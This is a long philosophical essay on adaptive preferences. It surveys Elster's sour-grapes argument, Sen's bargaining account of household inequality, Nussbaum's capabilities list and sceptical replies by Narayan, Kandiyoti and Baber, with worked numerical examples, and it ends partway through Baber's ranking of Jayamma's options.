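Suppose a woman values grapes at 10 and berries at 4, and eats grapes every day. Her ruler withdraws the grapes, and after a few months she values them at 3. She has lost 6 by her old wants but nothing by her new ones, since she now prefers berries and would refuse grapes if he offered them. Because her preference has reversed, she fails Elster's last test. She would have passed if her valuation of grapes had stopped falling at 4, since she would then have been indifferent between the two.

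Utilitarians disagree about her case. An *ordinal* utilitarian, who uses only the order in which people rank things, has no reason to choose between her old ranking, which put grapes first, and her new one, which puts berries first. A *cardinal* utilitarian, who measures amounts of satisfaction and adds them up, counts a loss of 6 whatever she says about grapes today, because she used to get 10 from her fruit and now gets 4.

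The cardinal utilitarian runs into difficulty when some people have to go without. In one hypothetical case, 100 of 1,000 people get grapes and the other 900 get berries. Because the 900 long for the grapes they see others eating, they get only 2 units of utility from their berries instead of 4. The ruler then bans grapes. Everyone's valuation of grapes drops to 3, and the 900 fully enjoy their berries again.

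| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the fruit they like best | 100 | 1,000 |
| Satisfaction of the 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Satisfaction of the 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Total satisfaction | 2,800 | 4,000 |

The ruler has raised total satisfaction by 1,200 without giving anybody anything. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much the longing reduces each person's enjoyment of berries. If the reduction is less than two-thirds of a point, the ban lowers the total. But if the ruler's officials only ask people whether they have the fruit they like best, the share who say yes will rise from 10 to 100 percent, however mild the longing was.

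In Elster's own example, options grow instead of shrinking. He supposes that people in Britain before the Industrial Revolution liked their way of life better than any industrial one. Industry then gave them more, and made them want more still. They now prefer industrial life to the old life, but they would prefer an even richer society to both, and not having it frustrates them so much that they are less satisfied than their grandparents were. Elster imagines them saying that they were happier before they got these fancy new things, although now they would be miserable without them.

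An ordinal utilitarian can't recommend either society, but a cardinal utilitarian must recommend the old one, just as he must approve of the ban on grapes. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. He also thinks we do not want to solve social problems by handing out vast doses of tranquillisers. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who said that the old rural existence, though cosy, was not worthy of human beings.

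A determined utilitarian could deny sharing the intuition, and Elster admits that nobody understands very well how much such intuitions should count. He also admits a gap in his argument. *The American Soldier*, a large study of the US Army published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Elster suggests that these soldiers had stopped adapting and begun to want promotion. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had given them excessive hopes. If Merton's explanation also fits the Industrial Revolution, a utilitarian can dismiss much of the frustration as the product of false beliefs, and need not condemn industry. Elster cannot separate the two explanations, because people who want something badly tend to overrate their chances of getting it, and people who rate their chances highly tend to want it more.

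Philippe Mongin, in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (1991), found further problems. Elster regards the new wants of industrial Britain as a gain in autonomy, but people who preferred the old life and then came to prefer the new one have reversed a preference, which fails his own test. Elster could answer that a reversal shows only that one of the two rankings was faulty, and that here it was the earlier one. That seems right, but an observer still cannot use the test to decide which ranking to distrust, and that is what we need to know about the woman with the berries.

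Mongin also points out that villagers in 1750 would have needed a premonition of industrial society to rank it. The woman in the example has at least eaten grapes. His other complaint is that ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, which makes it hard to say whether someone has lowered her opinion of one thing or raised her opinion of another. Berries end up one point ahead whether grapes fall from 10 to 3 while berries stay at 4, or berries rise from 4 to 11 while grapes stay at 10. Elster would regard the first change as typical of adaptation and the second as typical of character planning, but an economist who looks only at the gap cannot tell them apart.

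### Whether rulers can plan it

Rulers sometimes change people's wants on purpose, and Elster condemns this outright as an offence against autonomy. But he classes it as manipulation rather than adaptation, and doubts that it explains much of the contentment among subjects. The political theorist Steven Lukes had argued in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires one wants them to have, and that the powerful do this by mundane means, such as the mass media and the control of information.

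Elster thinks that Lukes conflates two claims. Lukes may mean that rulers deliberately make their subjects resigned. Elster, again following Veyne, finds this implausible, because rulers' behavior can inspire useful beliefs only when they don't intend it to. A king who visibly tries to be revered tends to look ridiculous. Or Lukes may mean that subjects become resigned because their resignation benefits the rulers. Elster agrees that it does but denies that this is why they become resigned. He thinks subjects give up their wants because they would find it unbearable to keep wanting what they cannot have.

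Mill would have disagreed with Elster. In Mill's account, men wanted willing wives and used girls' whole education to get them. In Elster's, a wife stops wanting what she cannot have to spare herself frustration, and her husband benefits without having caused the change. If Elster is right, women's wants should recover fairly soon after the law gives them more options, whereas if Mill is right, the effects of training from early childhood might last a generation or more.

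Later readers disagree about Elster's objection to explaining a belief by its benefit to rulers. Mongin thinks the objection is virtually unassailable. He says that if someone can show how the benefit feeds back to sustain the belief, that causal account is the whole explanation. Schliesser, in *Jon Elster's Sour Grapes*, a reassessment of the book after thirty-five years, criticizes Elster's attack on explanations of this kind. Mill's chapter contains a causal account that neither of Elster's readings of Lukes quite covers. Men found meekness attractive, and women who depended on men practised it. Women were meek partly because it suited men, even though no man had to plan any woman's desires.

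A ruler could also exploit adaptation without planting any desires, by removing an option and waiting for people to stop wanting it. Elster's doubts about planning don't apply to this strategy, because the subjects' wants adjust without further action by the ruler. However, the ban may make the option more attractive. Elster calls wants of this kind counteradaptive, and gives the example of someone who longs for London when he is in Paris and for Paris when he is in London. Psychologists have since run experiments on whether people who face a new restriction tend to want the restricted thing less or more.

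### When giving up is sensible

Most people would advise a friend to stop pining for someone who will never love him. Elster agrees, provided the friend changes his wants deliberately, but he thinks few people ever do. Breakey objects that this draws the line too sharply. People tell themselves to grow up, burn old photographs or make themselves go out. They know roughly what they are doing, even if they are not following a Stoic regimen, and it is hard to see why their new wants should not count as their own.

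Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who advised people to drop desires that were unlikely to make them happy. He applies the term even when the adaptation is largely unconscious. A person who adapts in this way avoids disappointment, anxiety and wasted effort. She also gains some independence, since, as the Stoic Epictetus said, anyone who can give or refuse what you want is your master. The fox goes further and mistakenly concludes that the grapes are not worth wanting, rather than that he is better off not wanting them.

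Breakey thinks many of Elster's examples involve a different process, in which people work up a distaste for something they cannot have and dwell on its defects, but still want it. This would explain why their distaste goes too far and why they change their minds so fast when the thing becomes available. If the woman in the example is like this, her valuation of 3 reflects a mood that the ruler's officials have mistaken for her preference, and she still wants grapes about as much as ever.

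Breakey uses a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who defended adaptive preferences in 2009, to show that adapted wants can be rational. Bruckner holds that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how she came by it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from it. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game. Taking away her racket because of how she came to love it would harm her.

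Amy's case is convincing partly because she now has other things to do. The wife Mill describes is a harder case. She learned as a girl that a good woman submits, so she will probably approve of her own meekness when she reflects on it, because she learned the preference and the standard by which she judges it from the same training. Breakey sees some of this danger. He cites Epictetus's remark that girls from the age of fourteen, seeing that men value them only for pleasure, begin to adorn themselves and put all their hopes in it. Breakey expects that people would not endorse such a choice if they knew of their other chances of happiness. But some women in Epictetus's time may have had few other chances, and they might have endorsed the choice however much they knew.

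Breakey also limits what an adapted preference can justify. A woman living under illiberal laws may sensibly stop wanting a career, and others should respect that in their dealings with her. But if she concludes that careers are wrong for her daughters, she is reasoning like the fox. This is a good answer to the ruler who bans grapes. He should not force grapes on a woman who now prefers berries, but he can't use her preference to justify the ban.

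### What is wrong with the fox

If people can adapt sensibly, Elster needs to say more precisely what goes wrong when they do not. His answer is that the planner acts on purpose and the fox does not, but this seems to count too many adaptations as autonomous. The philosopher David Zimmerman worried that it cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with very few options consciously eliminates the desires that make her unhappy. A slave who trained himself to want nothing beyond his quarters would apparently be autonomous, and by Elster's definition he might even be free. Elster does recommend that planners leave themselves some unsatisfied wants, because he thinks happiness requires them, but this doesn't show that the slave lacks autonomy.

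Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes does not. If the woman now ranks grapes below berries but still likes sweet fruit best, and knows that grapes are sweeter, her preferences do not fit together. A character planner would also have taught herself to enjoy sharpness, so that her reasons changed along with her ranking. A later article, *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, similarly replies to Dorsey's scepticism by arguing that some people who adapt make an error in reasoning, because they change the content of the reasons behind the new preference.

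Incoherence would be a convenient test because an observer could look for it without knowing anyone's history. But Zimmerman objected that Bovens was wrong to look for incoherence and had missed some important kinds of adaptation. A person might well adapt so thoroughly that her reasons came to match her ranking of the options, without ever noticing that she had changed. Her preferences would then be coherent, but Elster would still want to know how she came by them.

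In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn sides with Zimmerman on this. He agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn argues that adaptation works by *covert influence*, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what truly explains her preference and so has not decided for herself what to want. The fox can go on despising the grapes only as long as he does not realize that he despises them because they are out of reach.

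Colburn's account draws a sensible line between adaptation and character planning. The planner knows why he is changing and can go on knowing it. If he cannot change his wants by himself, he might even have an expert change them without his noticing, and he will still have made the decision that counts. The account also suggests that a visitor could tell the contented person where her preference came from and see whether she still holds it. The Pirzadi women whom Narayan described already knew what they lost through seclusion and valued it anyway, so their attitude does not seem to depend on ignorance.

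Passing this test does not establish that a person is autonomous. Colburn argues only that covert influence undermines autonomy, and leaves open whether its absence is enough to make a person independent. Zimmerman's self-abnegating slave knows why he has stopped wanting things. A ruler could also announce that he was banning grapes so that people would stop longing for them, and some of his subjects might see the point and cooperate.

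A woman who has never tasted a grape has no earlier valuation of 10 to compare with her present one, and a lifetime of habit may have kept her from forming a desire for grapes. An observer could tell her about the grapes she has missed, but he could not point to anything she had given up.

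## Sen and Nussbaum on contentment as a measure of well-being

Elster distrusted satisfied wants only when they had formed in the wrong way. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that satisfaction is the wrong measure of well-being however the wants were formed, and Nussbaum agrees. A woman who is content because she has never known anything better may still be anaemic, and a doctor can find that out without asking what she used to want. Sen and Nussbaum differ over what should replace satisfaction as the measure and who should decide.

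### The woman who answers for her family

Some scholars of India argued that the idea of personal welfare does not fit traditional societies there. They said that a typical village woman, asked by a visitor about her own welfare, will find the question unintelligible or tell him how her family is doing. Sen accepts that many women would answer like this but denies that they therefore have no welfare of their own. Women in the same society differ in how far they think of themselves as individuals, and a job or a political movement can change this. Besides, hunger and disease harm a woman whether or not she is inclined to answer questions about herself.

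Sen also thinks that in families where men and boys get more of the food and medical care, a wife who thinks only about the family helps to preserve that inequality. He writes that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", who come to regard the unequal arrangement as legitimate. He says there is much historical evidence of this but cites none at that point, so the claim rests mainly on his account of how households bargain.

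Sen rejects every form of welfarism. Utilitarians add up everyone's satisfaction, while other welfarists combine it differently, for instance by giving priority to the least satisfied. But a deprived woman who has learned to hope for little will not be among the least satisfied, so a government that followed this rule might help a prosperous man with a thwarted ambition instead of her.

Sen proposes to look at *functionings*, the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. A person's capabilities are the functionings really open to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* explains the difference with an example of Sen's. A woman on a religious fast and a woman with no food may be equally hungry, but the fasting woman could eat.

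Sen is still willing to include the ability to be happy among the capabilities, so a hungry woman who is cheerful is better off in one respect than a hungry woman who is miserable. He objects only to using her cheerfulness to measure everything else. But this leaves him without a single scale. A welfarist can immediately rank a cheerful, underfed woman against a miserable, well-fed one, whereas Sen has to decide how much each functioning matters. This is less of a problem when a wife gets less of nearly everything than her husband does.

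Sen also separates a person's well-being from her *agency*, her pursuit of whatever goals she has, including goals unrelated to her own good. A mother who skips dinner so that her children can eat may be succeeding as an agent while her health gets worse. Her contentment may be reasonable, because she cares about her children, but it is poor evidence that she is getting enough to eat.

### How a household divides what it has

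Economists had several ways of avoiding the subject of conflict within families. Paul Samuelson treated a family as if it were one person, and Gary Becker assumed that its members follow the wishes of an altruistic head. Sen started instead from a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

In Nash's theory, two people, such as a husband and wife, can cooperate or go their separate ways. Each has a fallback, which is how well off they would be without an agreement. Many ways of living together would leave both better off than their fallbacks. The couple can discard any arrangement if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Among those that remain, whatever is better for the husband is worse for the wife. Both therefore want an agreement, but their interests conflict over which one to choose. Sen calls such situations *cooperative conflicts*.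 Nash's solution is the arrangement that gives the largest product when the husband's gain over his fallback is multiplied by the wife's gain over hers.

Suppose a couple living together have 100 units of food a week, and each could get 20 alone. An even split gives each a gain of 30, and the product of their gains, 30 × 30 = 900, is the largest possible. If the husband took 60, the product would be 40 × 20 = 800.

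Sen thinks this leaves out how people perceive their own interests and each other's contributions. He offers no formula to replace Nash's, only three directions in which the outcome should move if nothing else changes:

1. If a person's fallback gets worse, she gets a worse deal.
2. If she attaches less value to her own well-being, she gets a worse deal.
3. If people think she contributes more to the family, she gets a better deal.

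Nash's theory already includes the effect of the fallback. If the wife has small children and no income, and would get nothing on her own, the product is largest when she gets 40 units and her husband gets 60. She may bargain with as much determination as before, but she has more to lose if they fail to agree.

Now suppose that she could get 20 alone, but has grown up believing that a woman needs only 30, and sees no benefit in having more. By her own reckoning, an even split gains her only 10 and her husband 30, so the product is 300. If she takes 30 and he takes 70, their gains are 10 and 50, and the product is 500, the highest they can reach. If a person needs 45 units to stay healthy, she is badly underfed. But she has everything she thinks she needs, so she truthfully tells a visitor who asks that she has no complaints.

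Undervaluing oneself does not always have this effect in Nash's theory. His solution does not depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility, so a wife who valued every unit of food half as much would still get 50. The wife in the example loses out because she stops counting her own gains early. She would also lose out if she counted some of her husband's meals as her own gains. That case is closer to the village woman who answers for her family.

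The table compares her with three wives who think they need 60 units. Each husband could get 20 units alone. To keep the sums simple, the paid job adds nothing to the household's total.

| | Could get alone | Thinks she needs | Gets | Feels short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife with the same fallback as her husband | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Wife with no income | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Wife who undervalues her needs | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
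| Wife with a paid job | 30 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

A survey would rank the worst-fed of the four wives as the most satisfied. If she then found a job and came to think she needed 60 units of food, she would get 55 instead of 30, but she would start to complain.

Nash's formula leaves out perceived contributions. One simple way to add them is to divide the 60 units the couple gain by living together according to what each seems to have contributed. If everyone credits the husband with two-thirds of the gain, the wife gets her 20 plus another 20. Sen says that families tend to judge contributions by how much money each person brings home. Time-use studies have found that women do a great deal of work for which they get little credit.

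The person who does well in one bargain tends to gain more education, more skill and more freedom to work outside the home, which improve their fallback position in the next. Sen calls this *feedback transmission* and thinks it can continue from one generation to another without anyone intending it. This partly supplies the causal link that Elster found missing between subordinates' resignation and its benefits to the powerful. A wife who thinks little of her own needs gets a smaller share, which leaves her with less schooling and fewer chances of paid work. Without those, she is less likely to start thinking of her interests as separate from her family's.

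### Earnings and survival

If Sen is right, women who earn money outside the home should fare better within their families. He quotes Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most of them had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and most said their families treated them better because of what they earned. Sen is a critic of self-reports, but these are easier to trust because women with wages of their own can complain more safely than the wives Mill described.

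The lace makers of Narsapur, whom Maria Mies studied, got much less out of their work, although their lace sold on the world market. They made it at home, supposedly in their spare time, and saw this as a supplement to their husbands' work, hardly as work at all. According to Mies, this left them unable to bargain for a fair wage. Earning money seems to help a woman less when neither she nor anyone else regards it as earning.

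Sen also compared whole regions, using 1980 figures on how many women did paid or other "economic" work and how long women lived, both relative to men. The figures leave out China.

| Region | Women's activity rate as a share of men's | Women's life expectancy as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Africa outside the north | 0.645 | 1.071 |
| Eastern and south-eastern Asia | 0.610 | 1.066 |
| Western Asia | 0.373 | 1.052 |
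| Southern Asia | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Northern Africa | 0.158 | 1.050 |

The two columns put the regions in almost the same order, and two random orderings of five regions would match this well only about one time in 24. Sen rightly draws no definite conclusion from this. Outside southern Asia, women's relative activity varies fourfold while their relative life expectancy varies by only about two percentage points. Relative to men, women in northern Africa did less than half as much "economic" work as women in southern Asia, yet they outlived men by 5 percent. The table mostly shows that women in southern Asia died unusually early, which could have many causes.

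Comparisons within India are more persuasive. Haryana and Punjab, where few women earned money outside the home, had 87 and 88 women for every 100 men, while Kerala had 103. Sen calculates that about 30 million more women would have been alive in India if it had had Africa's ratio of women to men. These figures do not depend on what women were willing to say about their lives. Researchers have since tested his better-known evidence, from surveys of self-reported health in India.

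None of this evidence isolates the part of Sen's theory that concerns contentment. Sen expects outside earnings to help a woman by improving her fallback position, increasing the credit she gets, and making her more aware of her own interests. A wife who knew her worth but stayed quiet because she had nowhere to go would also be likely to eat less and die sooner. The figures are enough to refute anyone who infers from the women's silence that they were not deprived, but they do not show that the women had come to accept their deprivation.

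### Vasanti, Jayamma and the boy who wanted to fly

Sen's examples are mostly groups of women. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, builds her argument around individuals she had met in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad but part of a woman's lot, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left him and supported herself with help from the Self-Employed Women's Association, an organization of poor working women.

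Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala that paid women less than men for heavier work and did not promote them. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children on hers, and she also did the housework. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest any of this or even think it was wrong. She accepted it as the way things were and saw no point in getting upset.

Only Jayamma's case is a problem for welfarists. Vasanti acquiesced for years, but she was not content, and anyone who measured her happiness would have found something badly wrong. Jayamma seems to have had no grievance. The philosopher Harriet Baber has since disputed that Jayamma preferred her situation in any sense.

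Nussbaum also talked to women in Andhra Pradesh whose villages had no electricity, teachers or bus service. They had not seen this as bad, because they had never known anything else. After a government programme for women reached them, they began asking officials for better services. Like the underfed wife who gets a job, they became harder to satisfy as their lives started to improve.

Nussbaum thinks it takes more than adaptation to what was possible to make these women's preferences suspect. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, recounts Nussbaum's example of a child who would like to fly like a bird and sensibly gives up the idea. Jayamma gave up hoping for equal pay in much the same way. Nussbaum distinguishes the two cases by arguing that people have a right to certain kinds of treatment, which includes fair wages for Jayamma's work at the kiln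 but not the ability to fly.

This makes a preference's history matter much less than it did for Elster. As Terlazzo shows, Nussbaum says that a habitual preference for going without literacy or political liberty should not count when a society makes its choices, whereas an equally habitual preference for having them should. If one girl's parents drilled her into loving school and another's into avoiding it, both preferences are products of training. Nussbaum can treat them differently only because she has already decided that people ought to have access to education.

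### Why better information is not enough

A welfarist can try to avoid that decision by counting only informed desires, the ones people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned well. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed versions of this view. A welfarist could then discount Jayamma's acceptance of her wages by arguing that she would have wanted more if she had known more.

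Nussbaum doubts that more information would correct adaptive preferences. Jayamma presumably knew what the men at the kiln earned, since she worked beside them. If she lacked anything, it was the thought that she was entitled to the same, which is a moral idea rather than a missing fact. Nussbaum also finds that defenders of informed desire bring in moral judgments. Harsanyi, for instance, excluded sadistic and malicious preferences, even though a well-informed person can have them. Nussbaum thinks that if theorists have to rely on moral judgments to decide which desires count, it is better to state those judgments openly.

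She states hers as a list of ten central capabilities, which governments should secure for everyone up to some minimum level. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from her book *Women and Human Development*, they are roughly:

1. Life of a normal length.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity, which covers free movement, safety from assault and opportunities for sexual satisfaction.
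4. Senses, imagination and thought, with enough education to use them.
5. Emotions, such as love, grief and justified anger.
6. Practical reason, or forming an idea of the good life and reflecting on it critically.
7. Affiliation, which covers friendship, concern for others and being able to live without humiliation.
8. Concern for animals, plants and the rest of nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation, property and the chance to seek work on equal terms.

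Vasanti's marriage violated the third item and Jayamma's job violated the tenth, regardless of how either woman felt. The fifth item bears more directly on contentment. If Jayamma could not feel angry about her low wages, then by this standard her calm was a further deprivation. This is plausible for someone worn down by a lifetime of unfairness, but we would need to be sure that she was unable to feel angry and had not simply decided that anger was a waste of energy.

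Nussbaum still gives desire a supporting role. She thinks the list is more credible if people's informed desires tend to agree with it, and she expects people who have acquired the central capabilities not to want to give them up. Mill similarly appeals to people who have tried both of two pleasures. Her expectation would also help with the case of Elster's labourer, who might end up preferring whichever place he was put in. If people merely got used to their circumstances, those who lost the vote should become as content as those who gained it. So if people resist losing the vote much more than they resist gaining it, habit cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is hard to make for capabilities such as reading, which people cannot unlearn.

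### Who settles the list

Sen has never adopted a list like Nussbaum's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks no list is complete, since people should always be able to revise it. He would leave the choice and weighting of capabilities to public reasoning, in which members of a society argue openly about what matters. Nussbaum came to accept that her list could change, but she wants governments to guarantee what is on it, and she complains that Sen has not explicitly rejected cultural relativism.

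Sen and Nussbaum are closer in practice than this suggests. For poor countries, Sen recommends looking at lifespan, nutrition, health and education, all of which are covered by Nussbaum's list. The disagreement matters more for someone like the comfortable Victorian wife. She would do well on food, health and schooling, so whether she was deprived would depend largely on how much weight one gave to political participation and control of property. Nussbaum has decided in advance that these are essential. Sen includes taking part in community life among his examples of functionings, but he would want people to discuss how much it matters.

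Public reasoning has a weakness here, because the people taking part may include allies of the kind Sen describes. If everyone in a village believes that girls need less food than boys, a village meeting will probably endorse the practice. Sen answers that discussion changes perceptions, and that social change often consists in making people face questions they had never asked. He warns against seeing women only as patients who need help, since their own political action may correct the biases. The women of Andhra Pradesh fit this description well. But somebody still has to judge when a discussion has been open enough for its result to count, and Sen does not explain how in his paper.

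### Whose intuitions count

Nussbaum does not have to wait for the discussion, but she has to explain where her list comes from. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her main method is to test theories against firm intuitions about what a dignified human life requires, such as the intuition that rape damages human dignity. Because some people's intuitions are mistaken or undeveloped, she would rely on the intuitions of people with varied experience who have tested their beliefs against competing ones. She likewise consults only informed desires.

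Alison Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, objects that this method gives people who already hold power the final authority to judge what everyone else says. Suppose ten women discuss whether girls should have as much schooling as boys, and four say no. If the organizer sets aside those four answers as uninformed, she can report that all informed women agree, but she could get a unanimous result on any question this way. Jaggar thinks this is illiberal, and that it looks neo-colonial when a Western philosopher sorts the opinions of poor women elsewhere. The four might also have noticed something missing from the list, and the method would not reveal it.

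Claassen and Düwell are sympathetic to the capability approach, but in *The Foundations of Capability Theory* (2012) they argue that the idea of a dignified human life cannot serve as the criterion Nussbaum needs for choosing the capabilities on her list. People who disagree about whether play or contact with nature belongs on the list are likely to disagree in the same way about whether a life without it is dignified.

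Nussbaum openly concedes that her notions of choice and practical reason are normative, and that many people do not reason in the critical way she has in mind. This does not answer Jaggar's question of what entitles Nussbaum to that norm.

Jaggar would keep the capabilities but justify them mainly through discourse ethics, on which a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and equal discussion. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* develops a proposal of this kind. This approach is better than Nussbaum's method at exposing the philosopher's own mistakes. However, Jayamma could not join such a discussion as an equal if she had no schooling, could not take time off from the kiln or feared what her husband would do. The organizers would have to secure several of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list for her before asking whether she agreed with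 it.

### What the choice is supposed to protect

Nussbaum's main defence against the charge of paternalism is that each woman may choose whether to use her capabilities. This defence fits Vasanti well, since she would have had somewhere to go if she left her husband, but nobody would have made her leave. It fits Jayamma less well, because a law on equal pay would raise her wages whether or not she had asked for it. But the law would restrict the kiln's owner, and it would hardly be an imposition on Jayamma unless he responded by dismissing the women.

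How much the defence protects depends on what counts as having a capability. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of someone in Los Angeles who could breathe clean air by moving away, but only by making great sacrifices. Similarly, Vasanti could in some sense have left at any time. Nussbaum therefore holds that having a capability requires more than permission. As Terlazzo explains with Nussbaum's example of literacy, being able to read requires a trained ability, which Nussbaum calls an *internal capability*, as well as access to books.

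Terlazzo argues that for many items on the list, the internal part includes caring about the thing in question. A woman who thinks sex is dirty is not really capable of sexual satisfaction, and a man who has learned to care only about himself is not really capable of concern for others. If that is right, a person can freely decline an item only if she already sees its value, and Nussbaum is no longer leaving the decision to her. The argument is weaker for some other capabilities, since an atheist who sees nothing in worship can still go to church, and a woman bored by politics can still vote.

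Terlazzo also complains that Nussbaum never defines adaptive preferences. Khader had already pointed out that Nussbaum relies on examples that seem obviously adaptive, without saying what they have in common. Terlazzo considers several definitions on Nussbaum's behalf. On one, an adaptive preference is any failure to want something on Nussbaum's list, but then a woman with every advantage who thought it wrong for girls to attend school would have an adaptive preference merely because she disagreed with Nussbaum. On another, it is a failure to want something that the person has never had the chance to have. This fits the examples better, and a woman's preference would no longer count as adaptive if she got the chance and turned it down after careful thought.

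Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum cannot accept this last step, because Nussbaum defines the faulty preferences by their content. Two women, one raised in privilege and the other in deprivation, might both conclude after reflection that schooling is wrong for girls. If deprivation is part of the definition, the privileged woman's view is not adaptive. The deprived woman's view remains adaptive, however long she reflects, unless she changes her mind. Nussbaum would respect both women's right to live as they choose, but she would refuse to treat the deprived woman as an authority on her own good. Terlazzo considers this a second kind of disrespect, and an especially unfair one, because it falls on people who have already suffered injustice.

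Nussbaum could reply that a government can guarantee education without saying that anyone who dislikes it is mistaken. Her later work moves in this direction, presenting the list as something that people with different views of the good life can accept for political purposes. Terlazzo finds that she keeps returning to the claim that the items make a life fully human, which is much harder for a dissenter to accept. But the government can provide most of what Nussbaum wants for Vasanti and Jayamma without relying on that claim, because a refuge or an equal wage is worth having for anyone who might want it.

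Terlazzo suggests counting a preference as adaptive if the person would probably not keep it after reflecting on it in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would then help identify the circumstances that get in the way, and if a woman still disagreed with the list after they had changed, we should take her at her word. Khader's standard instead keeps a shared idea of human flourishing. Terlazzo's test is attractive because it leaves the verdict to the woman herself, but someone has to predict that verdict until her circumstances improve. The kiln never offered Jayamma better-paid work, so Nussbaum could not know whether she would have turned it down.

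## The sceptics on taking people's preferences at their word

Some writers think Jayamma would obviously have taken a better job, and that theorists of adaptive preferences have mistaken women's lack of good options for damage to their preferences. Others accept that people's preferences adapt, but deny that this is a reason to discount those preferences.

### Women who know what the veil costs

Chowdhury explains in *Trapped in the darkness of purdah* that the Pirzada families look after the shrine of a Sufi saint four miles south of Old Delhi. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) uses the women of these families to attack two common pictures of women in other cultures. One is the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because someone forces her to, and the other is the "dupe of patriarchy", who veils because she agrees with everything about the custom.

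The Pirzada women fit neither picture. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that seclusion has kept them ignorant of much that goes on around them, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But many of them would feel uncomfortable in public without the burqa, and they care about their reputations and what their elders think. The burqa is also useful. A woman in a hurry can go out without changing her housework clothes. She can tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, and he will not recognize her if he passes her in the street.

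Narayan describes what these women choose as a bundle. A woman might want the respectability of the veil without the heat, but she has no power to separate them. Most people accept jobs on similar terms. An outsider would be wrong to conclude from her veil that she wants everything in the bundle or that she wants none of it.

Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion. A woman's choice would qualify even if she was under heavy social pressure and had only one morally acceptable option. Narayan calls this a thin notion of autonomy, and prefers it because of what governments might do with a more demanding one. She asks readers to imagine police officers chasing women who wear makeup and manhandling them while they scrub their faces. She does not object to governments protecting women from coercion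 or giving them schooling and jobs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy argues that thin accounts overlook how social norms affect people who are neither impaired nor coerced. It describes a successful, popular college student who regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a lot of time and money on them. She easily passes Narayan's test. That result seems right if the question is whether the state should intervene by force, but it does not settle whether she is living by her own values. Narayan suggests that people may be more realistic about their choices when oppression is blatant than when it is subtle. If so, the Pirzada women are a favourable example for her view, and a wife who lives comfortably with a gentle husband would be a harder one.

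### Protection in exchange for obedience

Women may also defend such a bundle because they have already made sacrifices for it. In *Bargaining with Patriarchy*, Kandiyoti (1988) uses the term *patriarchal bargain* for a society's rules about relations between men and women, which both sides go along with but can also contest. Women usually bargain from the weaker position.

Kandiyoti finds what she calls classic patriarchy in North Africa, the Muslim Middle East, and South and East Asia. Under this system, a girl marries young into a household headed by her husband's father. She brings no property of her own and takes orders from her mother-in-law. If she has sons, they will support her in old age, and one day she will give orders to their wives. A woman of fifty has spent years obeying her mother-in-law and is about to gain authority over her sons' wives, so it would be surprising if she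 welcomed a reformer who proposed to free them.

Kandiyoti contrasts this with parts of sub-Saharan Africa, where wives largely support themselves and their children. Women there openly resisted development projects that treated them as unpaid labour for their husbands. In one Gambian rice scheme, only men received irrigated land and credit. But the women had their own crops to tend, so their husbands had to pay them wages or lend them a plot. In the Mwea settlement in Kenya, where women had no plots of their own, wives commonly left their husbands because life became intolerable.

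Women's willingness to protest therefore seems to depend on what they stand to lose, which can explain a wife's silence without assuming that her preferences are distorted. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Kandiyoti is comparing two deliberately simplified types of society that differ in many other ways. She also thinks that bargains affect what women want. She says that they shape the less conscious parts of women's sense of themselves from early childhood, and that the prospect of authority over daughters-in-law encourages women to internalize the system thoroughly. A girl might obey at first for the reward and later come to believe that wives ought to obey.

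### What Jayamma would choose

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that critics such as Nussbaum confuse preferences with desires, which they think of as cravings that hurt when they go unsatisfied. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information, and a person can have it without feeling anything. Baber has dieted for so long that she no longer craves cheese and walks past it in the supermarket. But she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers it to tofu.

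Since a preference is also a comparison, Jayamma's decision to carry bricks shows that she prefers it to the other options she has, such as having no wages at all, not that she prefers it to everything else. Baber thinks her ranking goes roughly like this:

1. A better job, without feeling frustrated.
2. Her present job, without feeling frustrated.
3. Her present job, while feeling frustrated.

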